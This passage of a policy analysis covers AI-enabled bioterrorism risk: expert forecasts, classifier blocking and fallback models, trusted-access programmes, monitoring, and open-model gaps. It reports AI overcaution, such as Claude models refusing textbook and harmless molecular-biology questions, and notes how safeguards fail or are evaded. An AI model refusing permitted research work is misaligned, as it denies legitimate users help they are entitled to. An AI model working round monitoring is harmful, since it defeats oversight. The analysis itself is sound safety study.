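Fixed estimates also let policymakers weigh the lives a safeguard would save against how much it would hinder research. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI gives many more science graduates the skills and plans for an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar middle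 estimates, although the uncertainty was high. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the added risk would prevent about 1,200 expected deaths a year.

### How well do specialists see ahead?

Estimates like these depend on experts, whose record on AI and biology is mixed. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

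Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on the test after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, had already done so. By the specialists' own reasoning, the fivefold increase in risk they had expected in the next decade had already happened. They may have been wrong about how much the test result would matter.

The specialists were more optimistic about safeguards. In a scenario where AI had given half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, describes this as close to the original level of risk.

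A later survey found the opposite error. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but only about 5% did. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Forecasters with strong general records predicted 16%. The differences between these groups are uncertain because each was small.

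Specialists underestimated how quickly models would master a written test and overestimated how much models would help beginners in the lab. Both errors could come from treating test performance and lab work as closely related. They don't show that specialists are always too relaxed or always too alarmed.

The respondents also disagreed widely about the overall risk. The middle half of their estimates of the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. After they learned the trial's results, the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. One good experiment can improve the forecasts, but most of the disagreement was about things the trial did not measure.

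These surveys tested how well people could predict the answers to questions that somebody had already written down. No comparable score exists for thinking of questions that are missing, so even a forecaster with a perfect record might be no better at it than anyone else.

### What AI adds

AI could cause threat models to miss more strategies, because an AI model may produce ideas its evaluators would not think of. A model trained on work from many fields might connect two fields when no expert on the panel knows both well. Evaluators could easily miss the result, because an automated test gives no credit for an answer that isn't in its key, and a human grader may mark an unfamiliar idea as a mistake.

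Current evidence suggests that AI models still rarely produce new ideas in biology. Reviewers rarely found Claude Mythos 5.1's ideas new, which was one reason Anthropic placed it below CB-2. But rare events are hard to find in a small test. Suppose a model produced a workable new idea once in 100,000 scientific conversations. In 1,000 test conversations, testers would have a 99% chance of seeing none, while users would see about a hundred in ten million conversations. Most of those ideas would go to people with legitimate purposes, but the tests would have given the developer almost no warning.

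Another difficulty is that AI agents and specialised biological tools may together create capabilities that are "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation", as the Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026). Agents could open such tools to untrained users and also help experts do work that would otherwise be impractical.

The Forum based the brief on conversations with experts at its member companies and elsewhere, and called its findings preliminary. It reported no case of a combination causing harm, but it cited a recent assessment in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level, so the concern applies partly to current systems.

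Testing each system separately would miss these effects, but testing every combination is impractical. The survey of biological AI tools cited by Bengio and colleagues covered 375 tools, which can form 70,125 pairs. Adding a choice of agents, or allowing three tools at a time, makes the number far larger. Most combinations are probably useless or harmless, so testers have to guess which ones deserve attention, using the same threat model that may be incomplete. The Forum's warning at least makes part of this unforeseen danger a known category, though nobody can yet list everything in it.

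### Can unknown threats justify any restriction?

An argument from unknown threats is hard to disprove because no one can show that a measure is unnecessary without being able to describe the threat it is meant to stop. A company could use this reasoning to refuse every question about genetics, and a government could use it to ban open models. The same argument would apply to search engines and university libraries.

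The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised official assessments for dwelling on worst cases while giving little or no attention to real adversaries' capabilities and intentions. In December 2008 a US commission warned that, unless governments acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. A commentary in War on the Rocks pointed out that 2013 had ended without such an attack on America. This does not prove the warning wrong, because prevention may have helped, but a warning that remains plausible whatever happens is a poor basis for policy.

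Restrictions can also have effects that nobody foresaw. If a company blocked a vaccine researcher to guard against an unknown threat, it might leave people less prepared for a different one. So supporters of a restriction still need to explain which ability it would remove, from whom, and what legitimate work it would prevent.

Most attackers will probably use known routes. An untried route requires invention as well as execution, with no earlier success to copy, and Aum Shinrikyo failed even with known agents. As DHS noted, terrorists have limited ability to predict the consequences of an attack, and they would be even less able to predict those of an attack nobody has attempted.

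*Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes an exercise that supports this view. Participants in an expert workshop played a malicious actor with a particular AI capability for monitoring disease. When they tried to build the capability into a plan for misuse, the plan became less efficient than simpler alternatives, even though public debate had suggested that AI tools of this general kind could help people design dangerous agents. The participants also found less obvious risks specific to the system. Threat modellers who relied on the public debate would have spent effort on an unlikely use and missed more relevant ones.

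Even if most attackers choose known routes, unlisted routes can account for more than half of the harm that remains once defences are in place. Suppose 95 out of 100 attempts use known routes, five use routes that nobody has listed, and all have the same chance of success. For known and unlisted routes to cause equal expected harm, a success by an unlisted route would have to be 19 times as harmful as one by a known route. If defences then stopped nine out of ten successes by known routes, it would only have to be about twice as harmful. Good defences against known threats might also lead some attackers to look for other routes.

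For now, developers have good reason to put most of their effort into known routes, where they can measure what a safeguard achieves. The case for studying unknown routes gets stronger as those safeguards improve. It is strongest when the adversary is a state programme, because states have the resources to keep experimenting when attempts fail.

### Why not simply brainstorm?

A company could ask a group of imaginative experts to think of new threats, but their list would be an information hazard. An attacker who read it would no longer have to invent a strategy, while defenders might need years to respond. The list would be especially useful to Brown and Cox's uncertain attacker, who adopts whatever the defenders consider most likely to succeed.

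Organisers of forecasting studies have already faced this trade-off. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers kept a biological question out of the main tournament because they were concerned about information hazards. They asked about engineered and natural pathogens in separate one-off surveys instead. This reduced the risk of spreading dangerous ideas, but participants could not challenge one another's reasoning about pathogens as they could on other subjects.

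Other countries may also misread or copy a government's research into future threats. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) discusses a US biodefence centre that works largely in secret. Many biodefence experts worried about whether American research complied with the Biological Weapons Convention and whether other countries would imitate it. A state that explores possible weapons in order to defend against them may therefore encourage a rival to do the same, possibly for offensive use.

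Secrecy makes omissions in threat models harder to find. If two companies each keep a private list of threats, neither can learn from the other which threats it has missed. Sharing the lists would reveal those omissions, but it would also expose more people to dangerous ideas.

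## How do developers guard against threats they cannot list?

No list of threats is complete, and publishing a longer one can help attackers. Developers therefore also use measures that don't require an exact description of the threat. They add safeguards before anyone has proved a danger, block whole subjects, check who is asking, and monitor how people use a model after its release. These measures still depend on some assumptions about the attacker, and most of the people they hinder are legitimate users.

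### Several imperfect layers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five groups. The table gives an example and a limitation of each. The last column shows what happens to the safeguard if a developer releases the model openly.

| Group | Example | Limitation | After an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting capability | Removing dangerous material from the training data | Much of the same material supports vaccine research | Keeps some of its effect |
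| Shaping behaviour | Training the model to refuse | Changes how the model responds, not what it knows | Users can undo it |
| Detection and intervention | Classifiers and monitoring for abuse | Blocks some legitimate questions and raises privacy concerns | Does not reach private computers |
| Access control | Identity checks | Adds friction, and stolen identities can defeat it | No longer applies |
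| Support for outside defences | Help with screening DNA orders | Not every DNA supplier screens its orders | Still works |

In July 2025, only two techniques appeared in the safety frameworks of every Forum member: training models to refuse harmful requests, and automatically monitoring requests and answers. The Forum still classed identity checks as experimental or proposed, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since created access programmes that rely on them.

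A developer could deliberately teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, or secretly give worse answers to a user who seems malicious. The Forum warns that either of these proposed techniques could mislead legitimate researchers. If the model refused to answer instead, a wrongly suspected scientist would at least know to look elsewhere.

The Forum recommends combining imperfect safeguards that fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose three safeguards each stop nine harmful requests in ten. If their failures are independent, one request in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all fail on the same requests, one in ten does. Safeguards designed from the same threat model will probably miss the same threats. A second classifier trained on the same rules would therefore add little protection against an unforeseen threat. A safeguard outside the AI model, such as DNA screening,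 might add a good deal.

### Precaution without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter safeguards than the ASL-2 it had used for earlier models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company feared that the model could help a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, make a far more destructive weapon. Kaplan said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but did not claim to know that it was risky. Anthropic could return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that it did not need such strict protection.

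OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the company's definition of High capability. OpenAI treated the system as High anyway and activated the safeguards for that level.

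The best argument for acting this early is that a company can relax a safeguard within days of learning it was unnecessary, but it cannot take back advice a model has already given. OpenAI also treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

However, a temporary precaution can easily become permanent. Models keep improving, so a company that could not rule out a danger last year will usually find it even harder this year. The return to ASL-2 that Kaplan described was possible in principle, but Anthropic still treats its strongest models as having crossed the threshold for known weapons. If a company never expects to find the evidence that would lift a precaution, it should weigh the precaution's drawbacks as permanent.

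In both decisions, the companies were uncertain about a danger they had already described. Precaution can make up for weak evidence about a listed threat, but it protects much less against actors missing from the list, such as the specialists whose toxin projects Anthropic's classifier let through.

### Blocking almost all biology

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system passed it to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch (HLTH, 2026) and Claude Opus 5 by August. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards relaxed, only to selected biology researchers and to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure important software.

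A block this wide includes what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company classes biology questions as clearly harmless, very likely harmless, dual-use or clearly harmful. A perfectly accurate classifier could block only the last two groups. Because real classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic also blocks some questions that are very likely harmless. At launch, the margin covered a large part of ordinary biology.

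A classifier that blocks nearly all requests about biology will stop many whose danger nobody has recognised, whereas a narrow one is built to catch only the kinds of dangerous request its designers thought of. Even the broad classifier doesn't stop requests for help with the non-biological parts of an attack, such as planning and organisation.

The protection also depends on the weaker model, because a fallback gives the user whatever help that model will provide instead of a refusal. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can. That is probably true, but Opus 5 drafted a full grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour.

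On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier and reported that biology questions triggered about 85% fewer fallbacks in its tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should now reach Fable 5 far more often, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

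A researcher can therefore learn little from the 85% figure. Suppose that, of every 100 fallbacks at launch, 90 came from questions about health and schoolwork and 10 from professional research. Removing 85 of the 90 would produce the reported improvement, but all 10 research questions would still trigger fallbacks.

Anthropic verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no rate for the harmful requests it misses, so the figure doesn't measure safety either. Narrowing the margin was still reasonable, since few people who ask about a blood test are planning an attack. But it made the company rely more on having drawn the boundary of dual-use research correctly.

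### What the blocking cost researchers

Anthropic expected complaints, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. By August the excessive blocking had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

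Anthropic argues that blocking biology let programmers, lawyers and other users have Fable 5 at once, when the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. The argument is sound but incomplete, because biologists bore most of the burden of a decision that benefited other users and Anthropic's sales.

Researchers complain that safeguards are inconsistent as well as strict. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher recalls that a Claude Opus model refused textbook questions the same week it freely discussed the genetics of disease-causing viruses. If that is typical, the safeguards deterred students without reliably stopping more sensitive conversations. This is one person's experience, but the experts interviewed for a spring 2026 survey of the field also reported that safeguards often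 restrict well-meant use.

OpenAI also acknowledges, in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. Neither company has published an estimate of how much research its safeguards have delayed, so outsiders can't compare the delay caused by a wider margin with the risk it removes. Some of the delayed work may be on vaccines and diagnostics, which would be needed most in an outbreak that nobody had foreseen.

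### Judging the user as well as the request

Trusted access is the developers' main answer to these complaints. A virologist and an attacker may ask the same question, so developers check who is asking and unblock some capabilities for verified users. Developers also have less need to foresee every dangerous question, because most people can't use the strongest capabilities, whatever they ask.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved professionals use its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Researchers who want the advanced capabilities of Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model, apply through the same programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

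OpenAI has two main access routes. One gives vetted organisations fuller use of its ordinary models for biology, and the other gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biological research and drug discovery. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserves GPT-Rosalind for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance. At first only selected business customers could use it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September.

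OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out what the first route demands:

- The applicant must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation.
- The research must fit the institution's mission.
- The organisation must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who might misuse their access, and a named person who oversees use of the programme.
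- It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected unauthorised access or actual misuse.
- Unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this, it must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a successful claim over use that broke the terms.

These terms give the institution a strong reason to watch its own staff, whom a laboratory director can judge more easily than a software company can. OpenAI's special access programme gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation and monitors for abuse.

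Large pharmaceutical companies can meet the terms much more easily than small laboratories can. A university department in a poor country may have excellent virologists but nobody assigned to manage insider risk, and an independent scientist has no institution to apply through. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, and its terms include no mention of an appeal. But the committee that controls the restricted data from Microsoft's DNA screening study gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply. AI companies could do the same at little risk.

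Nationality is an even cruder test. Anthropic already excludes scientists in several countries whatever their purpose, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that lists of sanctioned countries will often not match the actual threats. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June 2026 to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction but kept the right to reimpose it. The immediate worry was that users might bypass the model's safeguards and use its hacking abilities, but a similar order about biology would shut out many scientists in American laboratories.

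A more basic weakness is that verification establishes who someone is but not what they intend. The government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed most identity checks, as would most of Biopreparat's staff. Trusted access therefore protects better against outsiders than against insiders or a state that controls the institution.

Verifying users can keep most attackers away from a model's strongest capabilities, but it can also make attackers more common among verified users than among users overall. Suppose 10 million people use a model and ten of them want to cause an outbreak. The developer verifies 20,000 biologists, one of whom is among the ten, and gives only them access to the strongest capabilities. This cuts the number of attackers with access from ten to one. But attackers are now fifty times as common among verified users as among all users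 (one in 20,000 rather than one in a million), and the verified attacker receives fuller answers than unverified users do. Developers should therefore monitor verified accounts at least as closely as ordinary ones, even though verified users may resent it.

Restrictions on access can also fail. Anthropic initially released Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners in April 2026, and reports of unauthorised access appeared within days.

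SecureBio wants the US government to replace companies' differing rules with a national standard that blocks unverified users from advanced biological capabilities by default. This could make the rules fairer and more consistent, particularly if applicants could appeal, but any error in the standard would affect every company. SecureBio also proposes independent testing of every model the government buys. It would probably gain from this because it sells biological tests to AI companies, although its argument does not depend on who does the testing.

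### Learning from what people do

Developers can notice a kind of misuse after it happens even if they did not predict it. Monitoring can therefore reveal gaps that a threat model and its tests share, as Anthropic found when it reviewed the five cases it published in September 2026.

OpenAI designed much of its monitoring for ChatGPT agent around time. The company concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, according to Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. A single borderline question is poor evidence of intent, but a long series of them may be better evidence. OpenAI therefore combined two approaches. It sorted biological content into three levels:

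- Red content directly assists weapons development and has no legitimate purpose, so the system blocks it at once.
- Yellow content has both legitimate and dangerous uses, and usually gets only a general answer.
- Green content is basic science that the model can usually share.

Automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns across a user's conversations. They can suspend an account or, in extreme cases, contact the police. OpenAI says in its system card that it uses its investigators' findings to improve its automated detection, so the software can then look everywhere for a form of misuse that one person spotted by hand.

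A developer can detect a pattern that takes months to emerge only if it keeps records for months. Anthropic's search for activity linked to state institutions covered 30 days, which could catch one stage of a long project without revealing the project's goal. Developers also agree to store little or nothing of what some business customers send, often because those customers handle medical or commercial secrets. Keeping records longer would give investigators more evidence, but it would also create a larger store of private conversations that could be stolen or misused. Developers could compromise by keeping only flagged conversations longer, but conversations that are part of an unforeseen threat are the most likely to go unflagged.

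Real attackers are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose a company monitors a million people who ask about biology, ten of whom mean harm. If its system flags nine of those ten and only one in a thousand of the others, it produces about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to examine more than a hundred innocent people's conversations for every attacker they found, and would need a biologist to interpret many of those conversations.

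Blocking and monitoring can work against each other. The Forum points out that a malicious user who is refused outright may vary their approach and become harder to detect. Monitoring without refusing would preserve the evidence, but the company would have to keep answering someone it suspected. The Forum says more research is needed on how to combine the two. Refusal seems clearly right for the most dangerous requests, because gathering evidence would not justify giving serious help with a weapon. The choice is much less clear for the dual-use questions in OpenAI's yellow category.

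No company can see what its users do on other companies' services, so the Forum recommends secure channels through which developers, governments and suppliers can report suspicious activity and newly found weaknesses. Anthropic did something similar in the first of its five cases. Privacy law and commercial secrecy make such sharing difficult, and trust takes time to build. Sharing could also spread a mistaken report about an innocent scientist from one service to the next, so companies that share names should also share corrections.

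Gounder stresses that Anthropic's blocking was voluntary and that no legal safeguards backed it. A company with weaker monitoring would have found fewer worrying cases and had less to explain to the public. This weakens companies' incentive to monitor closely, which is a reason to require some monitoring by law.

### Horizon scanning and agreed warning signs

Monitoring only shows what people have already tried. Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of change, so that developers can account for new capabilities in a threat model before anyone misuses them.

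*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), written for the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), combined expert interviews with a review of recent developments up to the beginning of April. It found steady, incremental progress in biological tools. The experts expected the largest change over the following two to five years to come from systems that design molecules, have them tested in a laboratory and learn from the results in a continuous cycle. Such systems could improve quickly and might remove the need for the laboratory expertise that now limits who can turn a design into something real.

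That forecast is useful to threat modellers because most current threat models treat practical laboratory skill as a major obstacle. Developers should therefore check regularly whether automation is removing that obstacle. As of spring 2026, automation had not removed it. The experts said automated laboratories could run particular workflows but could not handle the range of tasks that a human researcher does.

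The scan also shows how quickly such work becomes outdated. About a week after the interviews ended, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later the same month. Teran added a section on "step-changes" in what the leading language models could do, which fits poorly with the earlier finding of incremental progress. Frequent updates are probably the best remedy, and NTI had published its previous scan only in March.

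Interviews are also limited to what experts have noticed. A scan is still valuable because it may reveal a danger that one specialist knows about but AI developers have missed, and it requires fairly few resources.

Even after a successful scan, someone must decide what to do about the findings. Several experts told Teran that the field had concentrated on producing test results without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. Panjabi (2026) proposes a way to make that decision early. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, he recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those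 of earlier years, found no unexpected rise and advised waiting.

The agreed sign protected the officials against two opposite mistakes, ignoring a real emergency and reacting to a false one. It also didn't depend on where a virus came from, so it would have worked equally well for an outbreak that no threat model had included. Panjabi suggests three signs for AI and pairs each with a measure:

| Warning sign | Paired measure |
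|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent experts test models before release |
| A customer orders an AI-generated genetic sequence of concern, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers build marking and tracing into biological design tools |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Screening expands at DNA suppliers and automated laboratories |

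All three signs concern the barriers between knowledge and physical work rather than any particular weapon, so they are useful against threats nobody has listed. But the measures are mostly preparations. Independent testing, for instance, would help people notice the first sign, but a company would still have to decide whether to withdraw the model. Panjabi's Cambodian rule was stronger because it tied a specific observation to a specific decision.

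There are also no records of AI misuse as good as the emergency-room counts of patients, because nobody records when a novice secretly solves a laboratory problem with a model's help. Officials could use repeated laboratory trials instead, provided that they decided before each trial which result would trigger action.

Few such decisions have been made. On 6 October 2026 President Trump and leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal monitoring, independent assessment and oversight by company boards. According to Panjabi, it leaves the companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. The 90-minute order over Fable 5 shows what can happen when a government has not agreed its own rule in advance. SecureBio's plan would produce better signals, but SecureBio accepts that policymakers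 would still have to decide who declares a threshold crossed and what should happen next.

### Where openly released models escape

Most of these measures work only while the developer controls the model. Once people can run it on their own computers, the developer cannot pass their questions to a weaker model, check their identity, monitor what they ask or close their accounts. It also cannot recall the model if a warning sign appears a year later. The developer therefore has to take precautions before an open release.

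The gap also affects closed models, because a user refused by one company can turn to an open model. The researcher at bede.im put a routine question from a molecular biologist to two Claude models and four leading open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five answered. The biologist gave 85% to the best answers, which came from two of the open models, and 75% to the answer from Claude Opus 5. One question and one marker cannot establish that open models are better at biology. The question was harmless, so in this case the refusal only sent a legitimate user elsewhere.

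If the strongest closed models can do things that open ones cannot, their refusals still delay misuse until the open models catch up. The Frontier Model Forum expects capabilities to spread as training gets cheaper, so that one company's safeguards may eventually become obsolete if others release similar models without any. Developers and governments should use the delay to strengthen defences that do not depend on the model.

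One option is to restrict access to sensitive biological data before AI systems are trained on it. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on such data, according to Axios. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) summarises a RAND report from August 2026 that recommends a similar approach among nine measures. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, suggests tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can still use the data most open to misuse. Such controls would also affect developers who release their models openly, as long as the data were not already public.

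Data controls require someone to decide which data are dangerous, so they still depend partly on identifying threats in advance. The Forum warns that a model may also infer a harmful capability from combinations of training material that seem harmless. Restrictions would also slow a science that has advanced partly by sharing data freely. They make most sense for a few new datasets, where specialists can explain how the data could be misused.

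### Defences that work against an unknown agent

Some public health measures help even when nobody has identified the agent. Disease surveillance can pick up an unusual rise in illness before doctors know its cause, and a well-fitted respirator filters airborne particles whatever microbe they carry. In the harm formula, these measures mainly reduce the damage from a successful attack. They may also reduce the number of attempts, because an attacker who expects a quick response has less to gain, and Owens reports that RAND counts preparedness as a form of deterrence for that reason. AI can help too. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a programme that gives selected developers and governments free use of GPT-Rosalind for work on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines. Vaccines and most diagnostic tests have to wait until scientists identify the agent,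 and respirators do little against a disease that doesn't spread through the air. Stockpiles and surveillance also cost money every year, even when there is no attack. But they protect people equally well whether an attacker used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all.
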